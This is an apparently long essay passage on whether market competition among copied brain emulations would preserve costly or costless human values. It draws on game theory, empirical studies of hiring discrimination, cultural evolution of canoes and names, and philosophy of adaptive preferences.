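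How moral the survivors are depends on how often people of the same type interact. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index, *s*, which is in effect the chance that a member of a very rare type has a partner of the same type. The index is 0 when people meet at random and 1/2 between siblings, because if one sibling has inherited a rare trait from a parent, the other has it half the time. Their main result is that selection favours a degree of morality equal to *s*.

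The proof compares the existing population with a few newcomers. Suppose the existing population does *y* and the newcomers do *x*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *s* and earns π(*x*, *x*), and otherwise earns π(*x*, *y*). A homo moralis with *k* = *s* tries to maximise the average of these payoffs. If the existing population chooses its action this way, no newcomer can do better by choosing a different one.

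In the sharing game, a rare sharer among hoarders earns 3 × *s* on average, while the hoarders earn 1. A rare hoarder among sharers earns 5 − 4 × *s*, while the sharers earn 3.

| Chance that a rare type meets its own kind (*s*) | Rare sharer (hoarders earn 1) | Rare hoarder (sharers earn 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

When partners meet at random, hoarding wins whether it starts out rare or common. When *s* is 0.4, whichever type is rare does better, so the population would keep some of both. When *s* is 0.8, sharing wins from either starting point. If an employer staffs a project entirely with copies of one template, *s* is 1, and a line that shares earns three times as much per copy as a line that hoards.

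Mixed teams could have a similar effect if employers copy them whole, as Hanson expects. A hoarder on such a team lowers its output, which reduces future orders for everyone on it, including herself. Alger and Weibull (2016) extended their result from pairs to groups of any finite size. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) studied a population divided into groups that may come into conflict. People in that population act as if partly selfish and partly Kantian, but their behaviour also reflects a direct concern for how other members of their group fare. This concern arises from the group's limited resources and the risk of conflict, and its strength depends on such things as group size and how often people move between groups.

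The result gives a lawyer no reason to be moral towards everyone. If she can tell her own copies from strangers, then *s* is close to 1 when she works with a copy and 0 when she works with a stranger, and selection would favour someone who shared with copies and hoarded from strangers. Alger and Weibull did not let people choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) does, and finds that "parochial" types, which cooperate efficiently with their own kind, prevail even when people cannot see one another's preferences directly. In every stable outcome, people pair up with others who carry the same label. The models therefore support part of Millidge's claim that competition rewards cooperation, but do not show that it rewards kindness to outsiders.

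They also do not settle which motive produces the cooperation. Someone who cares about her partner may act differently from someone who asks what would happen if everyone did the same. Suppose each expects her partner to share. A homo moralis with *k* = 0.6 values sharing at 3 and hoarding at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, so she shares. An altruist who puts a weight of 0.6 on her partner's payoff hoards, because she would share only if that weight were above 2/3.

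In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) gave a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair the result. They also showed that it fails if players can settle into choosing between actions at random. In that case, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that no preference is stable against every other, because newcomers can always behave like the existing population for different reasons. A team of copies might therefore share reliably for a thousand generations while the reason they share changes by drift.

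### Art and jokes as advertisements

Art and play are harder to explain as forms of cooperation. Bostrom considers whether they survive as costly signals. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens who prefer large tails get healthy mates. Human jokes, poems and dances may likewise advertise a quick mind or a fit body. If emulations also needed to advertise their abilities, competition might preserve art that did nothing for their work.

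Suppose clients will pay 10 more for a contract if they believe the lawyer has a quick mind, and an hour of a lawyer's time is worth 1. A quick lawyer can write a good comic poem in two hours, so she gains 8 by writing one. A slow lawyer would need 20 hours and would lose 10, so a good poem is convincing evidence of a quick mind.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would last. The first is that many of nature's showiest displays evolved to attract mates, but emulations reproduce by copying. An emulated lawyer whose jokes won her a husband would not be copied more because of them. This argument doesn't cover displays aimed at allies, employers or rivals, and Bostrom's own examples of display include nations that build huge road systems and land people on the Moon.

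His second reason applies more directly to emulations. Banks already prefer an applicant's accounts to his expensive watch as evidence, and the auditors Bostrom imagines, who inspect minds, could certify abilities too. Like a display, an audit is hard to fake, but it costs an honest applicant much less. If the quick lawyer could prove her quickness with an audit that cost 0.5, she would gain 9.5 instead of 8 and would no longer have any commercial reason to write poems. She might still write them for pleasure, but she would have to pay for the hours.

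The third is that many costly signals are not worth preserving. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. A rich clan of emulations could show its wealth by paying for a public choir or by smashing hardware of equal value. Its rivals would learn the same thing either way, so the need to signal would not favour the choir. Bostrom compares the choir to a nightingale's song and the smashing to a toad's croak.

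### Cheaper substitutes

The audit shows a more general problem for values that survive because they are useful. Competition stops protecting them once something else does the same job with fewer resources. In his San Francisco talk, Carlsmith asked whether beauty, love and cooperation are tied so closely to power that even extreme competition could not separate them. He answered the claim that beauty is just good design, as in a gazelle, by saying that missiles are not actually that beautiful and factories are only "okay". He found cooperation a little more promising, but noted that people often cooperate with the strong without being nice to the weak.

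Several replies to Millidge make a similar point about friendship. One distinguishes caring about a friend for her own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. People who do the second may work out each time that friendliness is useful, or they may have worked it out long ago and now act from habit. The commenter thinks this makes little difference, because people easily drop habits that stop being useful, and gives the example of using one kind of appointment calendar for five years and then switching as soon as somebody suggested a better one. On this view, a person whose friendliness is only a habit will betray a friend almost as readily as one who calculates. The commenter says that caring about someone for her own sake is very robust, and that this is the kind of friendship worth having in the distant future.

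An emulation would have this robust kind of friendship if the person who was scanned had it. An employer could not talk her out of it, but he could copy somebody else. Suppose two emulations play 100 rounds of the sharing game, and both know which round is the last. Two real friends share every time and earn 300 each. A calculating worker with a friendly partner shares 99 times and hoards in the last round, so she earns 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 and her partner earns 297. Two calculating workers earn 298 each. With either kind of partner, a calculating worker earns more than a friendly one would, so her line of copies grows faster if nobody can tell the two apart.

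Calculating workers would eventually do worse than the friends they replaced. Once most people are calculating, everyone expects to be cheated in the last round, so no one has a reason to share in the round before it. If this reasoning goes all the way back to the start, they earn only 100 each. A commenter similarly warns that humans are exploitable because we tend to cooperate even when it does not benefit us. He says this works well until flexible, selfish competitors who copy themselves quickly arrive.

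The result changes if workers can see what kind of partner they have. Friends would choose to work with friends and earn 300 each, leaving the calculating workers to work with one another and earn 298 or less. Mind-reading could make a conscience unnecessary, but it could also help real friendship spread, because a friend could prove that she would not hoard in the last round. Calculating workers could prove the same thing if each left a deposit of 3 with a third party and lost it if she hoarded. Hoarding in the last round would then bring her only 2, so she would share, and both would earn 300 minus the cost of arranging the deposits.

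The outcome of competition would then depend on which guarantee was cheaper. If the deposits cost each worker 1, the calculating pair earn 299 each and the friends have a slight advantage. If the friends also spend 5 each on conversations that don't help their work, they earn 295 each and their lines shrink. In an apparent reply to his critics, Millidge agreed that competition does not systematically produce goodness, and claimed only that it can and that it did in human evolution. He thought cooperation in general might well be common among competing minds, but that it might not include humans or resemble the values people now consider good.

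## What have real markets done to costly and costless tastes?

In theory, two emulated friends who spend working time on conversation fall behind a pair who talk only about business. Human markets have acted on costly tastes like this for centuries, and economists have measured some of the results. Of these tastes, they have studied employers' prejudice in hiring most closely.

### A prejudice with a price

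The economist Gary Becker (not Robert Becker, who modelled patient savers) argued in 1957 that an employer pays for a prejudice out of his profits, much as scientists who value publishing pay for that taste out of their salaries. Suppose men earn 20 an hour, women earn 17, and they work equally well. An employer who dislikes hiring women acts as if an hour of a woman's work cost him her wage plus an extra amount, which Becker called the discrimination coefficient, *d*. If *d* is 4, a woman's hour seems to him to cost 21, so he hires men and spends 3 an hour more than he needs to. If *d* is 2, it seems to cost 19, so he hires women, and his accounts look the same as those of an unprejudiced employer.

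At this wage gap, competition can act only on prejudices above 3. But the gap may change. If unprejudiced firms grow and hire more women, women's wages rise. Once women earn 19, the employer with a *d* of 2 prefers to hire men, which costs him money, so competition can act on him too. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that only the least discriminatory firms would survive in the long run.

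If the gap closes completely, though, hiring only men costs an employer nothing extra, just as turning away a choral singer cost nothing when an equally profitable worker could replace her. Competition would have equalized men's and women's pay without making every employer willing to hire women.

Competition can also work through the sale of firms, as Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998) explain in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*. Suppose a firm would earn 100 a year under an owner who cared only about profit, but its present owner hires only men and earns 90. If he does this because he dislikes women, the firm is worth no more than 90 a year to him, and someone can profitably buy him out. If instead he enjoys the company of the men he hires, and values it at 15 a year, the firm is worth 105 a year to him and he will refuse any offer based on profit. Becker called this taste nepotism,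 and noted that competition to buy firms would not remove it, although rivals with lower prices still might. A clan of emulations that owned a firm and liked to employ its own members would be in the same position as this owner.

### Did prejudiced firms lose money?

Hellerstein and her colleagues matched workers' answers in the 1990 US census to the records of 3,089 manufacturing plants. If women earned less only because they produced less, plants with more women should have been no more profitable than others. But among the quarter of plants with the largest shares of their industries' output, those with ten percentage points more women in their workforce had profit rates 1.6 percentage points higher on average, or about 6 per cent more profit. The researchers found no clear relationship among the other plants.

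Becker's theory predicts this difference. A plant that rivals can easily undercut has no spare profit to spend on prejudice, while a plant with market power can give up some profit and stay open. The comparison covers plants in the same narrowly defined industry, but plants that were better run for other reasons may still have employed more women.

The researchers then followed the plants from 1990 to 1995. Among plants with the largest output shares, those with few women did not grow significantly more slowly, and their owners were not significantly more likely to sell them. Hellerstein and her colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for the effect of competition to appear. Still, some owners seem to have given up several per cent of their profits each year without falling behind their competitors. An owner of scarce hardware in an emulation economy could probably afford a costly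 taste for that long too.

### Did they close sooner?

Small new firms have much less room for error. *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2010) uses Austrian social security records to follow 29,935 firms that opened between 1978 and 2003. The records don't include owners' attitudes toward women, so the paper uses the share of women on a firm's staff after a year, compared with the industry average, as a proxy for prejudice. Firms in the lowest quarter closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle, and the median firm in the sample lasted a little over six years. Firms with unusually many women lasted about as long as those in the middle.

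A low share of women is a poor sign of prejudice in a firm with five employees, because a fair employer could easily hire four men by chance. It is a better sign in a larger firm, and the relationship was stronger among firms with at least ten employees. Prejudiced owners could also adapt. Among firms that survived for five years, those that started with the fewest women increased the share of women the most. In the Price equation, this is change within a line, and it happened alongside selection between firms.

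Weber and Zulehner also tried to separate the effect of the owner's attitude from that of the make-up of his staff. In some regions and industries, more men than women were looking for work when a firm opened, so even an unprejudiced employer would have hired mostly men. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that firms that opened under these conditions also faced a greater risk of closing. If so, competition was acting on the wage bill, regardless of the owner's attitude toward women.

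However, competition did not eliminate the prejudice. In the researchers' model, the most prejudiced owners keep leaving, but new owners keep arriving with the same range of prejudices, and few of them know at first how much their tastes will cost. In the version published in 2014, Weber and Zulehner add that firms with few women closed faster where competition was stronger.

Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, used a more direct measure of discrimination. In 2004 she and her colleagues sent teams of young men to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York. Each team had one white, one Latino and one black man, matched for age, appearance and manner, with invented CVs that showed the same education and experience. Employers called back or offered a job to 31 per cent of white applicants, 25 per cent of Latino applicants and 15 per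 cent of black applicants.

Pager found 139 of these employers in a commercial database and checked which were still in business in 2010, after the financial crisis. Of the 33 that had treated the black applicant worse, 36 per cent had closed, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. The result changed very little after adjusting for size, sales and industry.

That is about 12 closures out of 33 and 18 out of 106. If three of the 12 had stayed open, the rates would have been 27 and 17 per cent, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Pager also warns that discrimination may not have caused the closures. Many employers told interviewers that they hired on a "gut feeling", and someone who hires that way may also invest and borrow that way. Prejudiced employers could then go out of business because of their poor judgement, even if their prejudice had cost them little.

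### How fast was the selection?

In Pager's sample, about 64 per cent of the discriminating firms survived for six years, compared with 83 per cent of the others. At that pace, the number of discriminating firms would halve relative to the others in about 16 years if no new ones opened. The Austrian data give a similar figure of about 20 years, assuming that half the typical firms close within 6.25 years and half of those with the fewest women close within 4.75 years. This estimate is crude, because the researchers did not see a closure for three quarters of the firms.

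The same handicap would probably affect emulations much sooner. Women working full time in Austria earned about 12 per cent less than comparable men from 2003 to 2005. If they were equally productive, a firm that gave a quarter of its posts to men instead of women paid about 3 per cent more in wages. In the crowded market, where an hour's work sells for 1.00 and costs 0.95, an extra cost of 3 per cent takes more than half of the 0.05 margin. A line that paid this extra cost and reinvested everything would fall to half its initial size relative to its rival in about 23 rounds, while the rival doubled less than twice. If the rival doubled every month, this would take less than two months.

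Human firms are slower partly because they rarely reinvest everything. An owner can also accept a lower income for years, and customers often stay with the shop they know. Pager lists other obstacles that economists have proposed, including the cost of replacing staff and the difficulty of finding good workers outside one's own circle. An employer of emulations can avoid most of these obstacles by ordering another copy of a proven worker.

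The three studies are evidence about employers' tastes, so they apply directly to the employer who loses money by turning away choral singers, but only by analogy to a singer whose garden adds to her running cost. The analogy is reasonable because both tastes reduce the profit from an hour's work. But the prejudiced owner chose to pay for his own taste, while the singer's employer decides whether to pay for hers or copy somebody else.

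### When customers share the taste

An employer can hire the people his customers prefer without losing money. Suppose clients pay 30 for an hour with a counsellor from a group they like and 27 for an hour with an equally good counsellor from another group. If competition among employers raises the first counsellor's wage to 20, they will offer the second no more than 17. At those wages they earn 10 from either, so an employer with no prejudice gains nothing extra by hiring the less popular counsellor. If he pays both 20 out of fairness, he earns only 7 from the less popular one, and competition works against him.

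Hellerstein and her colleagues use this part of Becker's theory to explain why customers' prejudices should not affect profits. The same holds for a supervisor who dislikes managing women and asks for more pay to do it. Employers with many women on staff will look for supervisors who mind less, and in the end each supervisor's pay reflects his prejudice and firms earn the same profit. A taste can therefore last indefinitely in a competitive market if customers or supervisors bear its cost themselves.

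The unpopular counsellor would do worse as an emulation. A human counsellor can stay in work by accepting 17, but an emulation's pay cannot stay below her running cost for long. If her hour sells for 0.97, a popular rival's sells for 1.00, and each costs 0.95 to run, the employer earns 0.02 an hour from her and 0.05 from her rival. He will order copies of the rival, even if he has no preference himself. The difference in popularity would then affect how many copies of each emulation exist, rather than their wages as it does among humans.

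The supervisor's prejudice would matter less among emulations, because an employer needs only one able template who does not share it.

### Scruples that cost money

Refusing to hire children can cost a firm as much as refusing to hire women. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) extends Becker's reasoning about discrimination to ethical choices such as refusing to hire children. He assumes that owners value ethical behaviour but spend less on it when they are poorer.

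Suppose a shoemaker sells 10,000 pairs a year, and each pair costs 10 to make with adult workers or 9 with children. Refusing on principle to hire children costs him 10,000 a year whatever the price of shoes. But if his rivals hire children and cut their prices, that 10,000 becomes a growing share of the income he could have had.

| Price of a pair | Income if he hires adults | Income if he hires children | Share of possible income he gives up |
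|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 25% |
| 11 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% |

Most owners would give in at some point in this table, though they might care about children as much as ever. An owner with savings could hold out longer.

In Shleifer's account, competition between firms spreads bribery that cuts their costs but not bribery that raises them. A firm may bribe a customs officer to charge less than the full tariff. This lowers its costs, so its rivals have to bribe him too or lose sales, and neither the firm nor the officer has a reason to tell the police. An official may also demand a bribe for a permit that the firm is entitled to anyway. This raises the firm's costs, so the firm has reason to complain.

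The second kind is still common. Shleifer's explanation is that officials also compete. In some countries senior officials auction off junior posts, and the candidates who expect to collect the most in bribes can bid the most, so honest people cannot afford the job. So whether a value costs its holder anything can depend on which competition we look at.

His other examples are high pay for executives, misleading company accounts and commercial activities at universities. He uses all five to illustrate his argument and does not measure how much competition contributed to any of them. He also thinks moral pressure works best on organizations with money to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more, or universities with large endowments.

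Shleifer ends hopefully, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour. This part of his argument fits emulations badly. In Hanson's forecast, growth adds more workers while each one's pay stays close to running cost, so only the owners could become rich enough to pay more for ethical behaviour.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, are less worried about competition. In their analysis, it does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, and profitable suppliers behave as they did before. But they find that intense competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and not-for-profit organisations, both of which may need protection.

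### Does competing make people behave worse?

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked independent teams of researchers to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. In January 2022 they ran 45 of the designs, with 18,123 participants in total. Every design randomly assigned people to compete or not.

In one design, participants solved puzzles for five minutes, reported their own scores and received £0.10 for each answer they claimed. Those in the competing group got another £0.70 if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival. In another, the competitors were in groups of 25, and whoever did best at a dull on-screen task won £10. Afterwards all the participants decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

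On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved less morally than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. The true effect varied widely across designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect.

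If competition harms morals by putting moral people at a disadvantage, the harm should be larger when cheating or meanness helps someone win. Such behavior helped people win in 26 of the designs, but Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect of competition between these and the others. The comparison had limited statistical power, and the stakes were small.

These experiments measure whether people change when they compete, which belongs to the Price equation's term for change within a line. They do not measure who would be copied afterwards. Suppose half of the people solving puzzles always report an honest score of 10 and the other half always pad it to 12, whether or not they are competing. An experiment would show no effect of competition on behaviour. But if we pair people at random, the padder wins every mixed pair, so three quarters of the winners are padders. If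 an employer copied only the winners and paired the copies at random, about 94 per cent of the next winners would be padders.

Selection among emulations could therefore be very strong even if the average effect on human behaviour is small. An employer who checked the scores would reverse the result, because he would be paying for accuracy.

### Canoes

Costless traits are harder to study because nearly everything takes somebody's time. Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, compared functional and symbolic features of Polynesian canoes. According to a news report, *Human culture subject to natural selection, Stanford study shows* (2008), the functional features included how builders in Tahiti attached an outrigger and how builders in Samoa sewed a canoe together with coconut-fibre cord. These might decide whether a voyage succeeded. The symbolic features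 included painted paddles, inlaid shell and the carved figurehead of a Maori war canoe, which presumably did not affect whether the crew survived.

Rogers and Ehrlich found that the functional features changed more slowly, and concluded that natural selection had apparently slowed their change. This is plausible because, as *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* points out, voyagers with better boats would have survived long crossings more often and passed on their designs. Trying a new figurehead did not put a builder's life at risk. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* describes the same pattern in comparative studies of other societies, where traits tied to the physical environment change more slowly than those tied to social life.

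If this is right, a trait that selection does not act on can change freely, and after enough time little of the original may be left. The hull kept its form because a bad one could drown people, but no such danger kept the carving from changing. A lawyer's drafting skill would be like the hull, since employers would notice any decline. Her love of choral music could fade or turn into something else without affecting demand for her work.

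The canoe evidence has weaknesses, though. According to *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, a review of this research, selection on hulls is difficult to distinguish from biases in how people copied them. For example, apprentices might have copied an outrigger faithfully because their teachers insisted on it, whether or not the old design was safer. The review also describes later work which found that neither kind of feature follows a family tree, as both should if each island had inherited its designs only from its parent settlement.

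The decorations may not have been neutral either. Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, say that symbolic traits were probably under cultural selection for rapid divergence. If islanders wanted their canoes to look different from their neighbours', the decorations changed quickly because people cared about them. Figureheads also took carvers' time, and they survived although they did not help the canoes sail. Tastes among emulations could also change quickly if rival lines wanted to be easy to tell apart.

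### Names

A baby's name comes closer to a costless trait, because one name is as easy to give as another. In 2003 Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley compared the popularity of American baby names in the twentieth century with a model of random copying, which adds occasional new names to Wright and Fisher's model of drift. In the model, a few names become very common by luck while most stay rare. The real names had the same kind of distribution.

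This match does not prove that parents copy at random, since other processes can produce similar distributions. Mitchell Newberry and Joshua Plotkin reported in 2022 that common names tend to become less popular over time and rare ones more popular, as if parents preferred novelty. Neither result depends on one name being better than another.

Names can also matter to other people. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004 that employers in Boston and Chicago made about 50 per cent more callbacks for invented CVs with names common among white Americans than for equivalent CVs with names common among black Americans. A name costs its holder nothing and has no effect on her work, but an employer's prejudice against it can still reduce her income.

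Drift would eliminate emulations' costless private tastes faster than it eliminates names if only a thousand buyers decided whom to copy. Suppose each buyer picks one of the thousand current templates at random in each round. If only one template loves choral music, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody picks her in the first round and the taste disappears. After ten rounds, about 84 per cent of the tastes that only one template had at the start would be gone.

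Parents keep inventing names, so the supply never runs out. But a population copied from a thousand templates would permanently lose its rarer tastes unless engineers scanned new people or the copies developed new interests.

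## Is a value preserved if it is never acted on?

Suppose the only template who loves choral music survives every round by luck, and a hundred thousand copies of her end up loving it as much as she did. If they have no time to sing or listen, and no money to pay anyone else to sing, the world has no more choral music than if they were all indifferent to it. Selection did not remove their love of music because that love never changed what they did, which is also why it never produced any music.

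This is a problem for anyone who finds it reassuring that selection cannot act on a hidden value, because the things people fear losing are mostly activities. The pleasures that disappear in Bostrom's world of all work and no fun, such as dancing, friendship, parenting and sport, all take time, and most need other people. Sotala's longer list of traits found in cultures all over the world includes some attitudes, such as hope, empathy and admiration for generosity. An emulation could keep these through a working day without breaks, but it would have little to admire if nobody were able to be generous.

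Some values can be acted on at almost no cost to an employer. A lawyer who takes pride in a well-made contract, or who runs through a chorale in her head while she waits for a client, is doing what she values. The difficulty is with values that take up hours or hardware that a competitor would use for growth.

### The guard, the parents and the children

In his San Francisco talk, Carlsmith separated labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. His example is a family that hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard does the work, the parents' love for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Today the three often go together, since many people work for their own benefit and toward their own goals.

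Any of the three can disappear while the others remain. Suppose an owner who loves music pays for a concert hall and a choir. If machines replace the builders, the labour has changed but the concerts go on. If her heirs lose interest in music but tourists buy tickets, the choir continues without the value that created it. If competition takes all her spare income, the choir closes but she still loves music. The overworked lawyer's situation is like this last case.

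A value can also be realised even if its holder never acts on it. If the lawyer wants choirs to exist and a rich clan pays for one, she gets what she wants without giving up an hour of work. But if she wants to sing, she has to do it herself. Carlsmith assumes that, in the long run, good things will exist only if somebody with power is trying to bring them about, though he admits this is not obvious. If he is right, music lovers without power would depend on the rich to want music too.

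### Is wanting enough?

Bostrom writes that some people who value play and friendship might survive a long struggle with more efficient rivals, but only by losing these inclinations or keeping them "perpetually suppressed" to stay competitive. Whether suppression is better than loss depends on what we think is good about having a value. The table gives three possible views, using the example of a lawyer who may or may not want free evenings.

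| | Having the value is enough | Only its realisation counts | An unmet wish is worse than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants free evenings and gets them | Good | Good | No better than not wanting them |
| She wants them and never gets one | Good | No value | Bad |
| She does not want them | No value | No value | Neutral |

In *Value Theory* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka describes a theory that offers some support for the first view. On this theory, if other people's pleasure is good, then it is also good to desire it for its own sake, to pursue it and to take pleasure in it. An emulation who wants strangers to be happy but can do nothing for them would then still have something good about her. Most people would probably think better of her than of a colleague who didn't care.

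But her concern is good because happiness is good, so we cannot say that nothing is lost if the happiness disappears. Imagine two worlds in which everyone wishes everyone else well, but everyone is exhausted in the first and rested in the second. If having the value were enough, we would have no reason to prefer the second world, but the people in both worlds would prefer it. The suppressed emulation also has only part of what Hurka describes, because she desires other people's pleasure but cannot pursue it and has no success to take pleasure in.

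The second view fits most desire theories, which say that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. Hurka says most supporters of these theories think the desired state is what is good, and the desire is only a condition of its being good. If the good were instead the combination of a desire and its satisfaction, people should cultivate intense desires that are bound to be satisfied, such as a desire for grass to be green, and employers could do a great deal of good by copying workers who had such desires. On the more common version, the hundred thousand copies' love of music does them no good until they get some music.

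Hurka also describes a man who wants his co-workers' respect and believes he has it, while they ridicule him behind his back. A desire theorist can say this makes his life worse even if he never finds out. An employer might give a lawyer a vivid memory of an evening off that nobody ever had. She would feel as if her wish had come true, even though it had not.

Realising a value may not be enough to preserve it either. Suppose an employer runs a company choir because it improves morale, and staffs it with copies of a good singer who doesn't care about music. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that what is good for someone might be to engage in worthwhile activities and also strongly want to do so. On this view, the indifferent singer and the music lover who never hears a choir are each missing half of something valuable. The combination seems closer to what people fear losing than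 either half alone.

### Would she be better off without the wish?

Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference. If he is right, an unmet wish is worse than no wish, since it is worse than a satisfied one. Copying would make this important. If a hundred thousand copies of a lawyer all long for an evening off and never get one, selection does not reduce the number of unmet wishes as long as the wish does not affect their work.

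However, anyone worried by Bostrom's scenarios will find the implications of Fehige's view hard to accept. If a world is good or bad only because of the preferences in it, a world of mindless modules with no preferences is as good as one where everybody gets everything they want. Drab labour is also harmless if the workers want nothing else. Someone who thinks these worlds are disasters has to say that loving music and hearing it is better than never caring about music. It then no longer follows that an unmet wish is always worse than no wish, although it may be if it hurts.

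Market selection has some influence on whether people mind losing their evenings off, because it favours those who stay cheerful at work without them. But the people who remain will include some who hardly mind and others who mind a great deal but work just as well, and their contracts would not show which were which.

An unmet wish can also be worth keeping because people may be able to satisfy it later. If wages rose or the competition ended, people who still wanted free evenings would take them, while people who had stopped wanting them might go on working.

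### Sour grapes

In a fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used this fable to introduce what he called adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit what they can get. A lawyer who has had no free evenings for twenty subjective years may likewise come to think evenings off are boring.

If satisfying desires is all that matters, changing a desire to fit the world should be as good as changing the world to fit the desire. Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives two of Elster's objections. If people can adapt to anything, whatever we do will satisfy them, so the theory does not tell us what to do. The theory also seems wrong about the fox, who would have been better off with the grapes. Elster's earlier essay "Sour grapes" (1982) argues that the fox's indifference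 is a poor justification for denying him the grapes, because he became indifferent only when he believed he could not have them. Similarly, an employer could not justify the lawyer's hours by saying that she no longer minds them, if she stopped minding because of the hours.

Some adaptation is sensible. If a copy longs for her template's husband, who died before anyone could scan him, she might be better off without the longing. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it sometimes seems right to satisfy a preference by changing it. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately try to want only what they can have. Elster called this character planning and did not condemn it.

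In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), the philosopher Ben Colburn explains the difference by what the person can know. He argues that adaptive preferences have explanations that the person is necessarily unaware of, so she has not really decided on them for herself. The fox's trick works only as long as he does not see why he is doing it. Colburn also mentions Elster's observation that unconscious adaptation tends to go further than it needs to. A lawyer who could have one free evening a month would, if she planned carefully, learn to be content with one. If she had instead persuaded herself that evenings off were boring, she might not take even that.

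Emulations might not need to persuade themselves out of a wish, because they could ask an engineer to remove it. Colburn notes that someone who deliberately hands herself over to an expert in covert persuasion would still be making a conscious decision. By this standard, the lawyer who has her longing removed is planning her own character. But Colburn also cites David Zimmerman's worry that Elster's account cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which people deliberately eliminate desires that make them unhappy because their options have shrunk dramatically. Self-abnegation is a fair description of what the lawyer does. She may have chosen freely and reasonably, but the problem may still be her working hours.

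One such change could also lead to more. Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing to her, so she adjusts her brain a little more.

Researchers could check whether an emulation's preferences had adapted, which nobody could do for the fox. They could start a copy of the lawyer archived before the long hours began and offer her a free evening. If she wanted it, something since then must have made the current copy indifferent, although it might have been age or experience rather than her hours. Without such a check, satisfaction surveys would be misleading. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* warns that people who have adapted may report more well-being than their circumstances justify.

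Spurs would hardly adapt, because none would live long enough to stop wanting free evenings. If a line started its spurs from the same archived copy every morning, those on the thousandth day would want free evenings as much as those on the first.

### Why a hidden value is undefended

A taste that selection does not act on is free to change, like the carvings on Polynesian canoes. Suppose 1 per cent of copies lose their drafting skill in each round, through ageing, retraining or a careless upgrade, and those copies then get 10 per cent fewer orders. The population will settle at about 90 per cent skilled, because at that point employers drop unskilled copies as fast as accidents create them. If copies lose their love of choral music at the same rate, nothing removes those that have lost it, and after 500 rounds fewer than one in a hundred will still have it.

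*Evolution Won't Go Away* (Cato Unbound, 2014), a reply to Hanson about how far selection would reshape alien species, argues that evolution can be extremely slow because there is no pressure to change something that works very well. Selection also resists changes that would make such a trait work less well. But a taste that does not affect output is under no pressure either to change or to stay the same.

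Sotala gives the example of fish in a dark cave, which lose their sight within a few thousand years because those that do not waste energy on eyes do better. A value that uses no resources would not disappear for this reason. It would last until enough accidental changes had removed it, which would take longer if such changes were rare.

Exact copying could prevent most changes in private values. If a firm starts every new lawyer from the same archived scan of a lawyer who loved music, each one will love music as much as she did. But the archived lawyer does not know about recent laws or new clients, and whatever she learns may change her. Bostrom thinks that ruling out such changes might require a completely static society that banned experiments and improvements, which he considers undesirable in itself. Copying would therefore protect private tastes best in jobs that rarely change.

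Music lovers could also pay for regular checks on the copies, since an employer has no reason to. But the cost would make their love of music visible to selection, as it does for a clan that checks on its descendants.

Carlsmith mentions a change that selection might even reward, in which people come to value for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means. Suppose a clan is saving to fund future choirs, but some members gradually forget about the choirs and simply like being rich. While everyone is saving, both groups' wealth grows equally fast. When the members who still care about choirs start to spend, the others keep saving and become richer than them.

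A value can change without getting worse. A lineage that stopped loving choirs might come to love string quartets. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* criticises the argument that future AI systems will embody little value because valuable states of mind are rare. It objects that the same argument would apply to any of our descendants who change. This is a good objection to the claim that every change is a disaster, but it does not show that accidental changes would replace old values with equally good ones.

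### A shrinking share of the future

Hanson argues in his post *On Evolved Values* (2021) that people who are content with their values can spend their resources on them now, but that tendencies like theirs will then make up a declining fraction of future behaviour. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of her own line's growth reduces the share of people in later generations who build bridges. Similarly, if your efforts make the colour purple popular but slow the growth of people like you, purple will eventually decline because too few people will be left to promote it.

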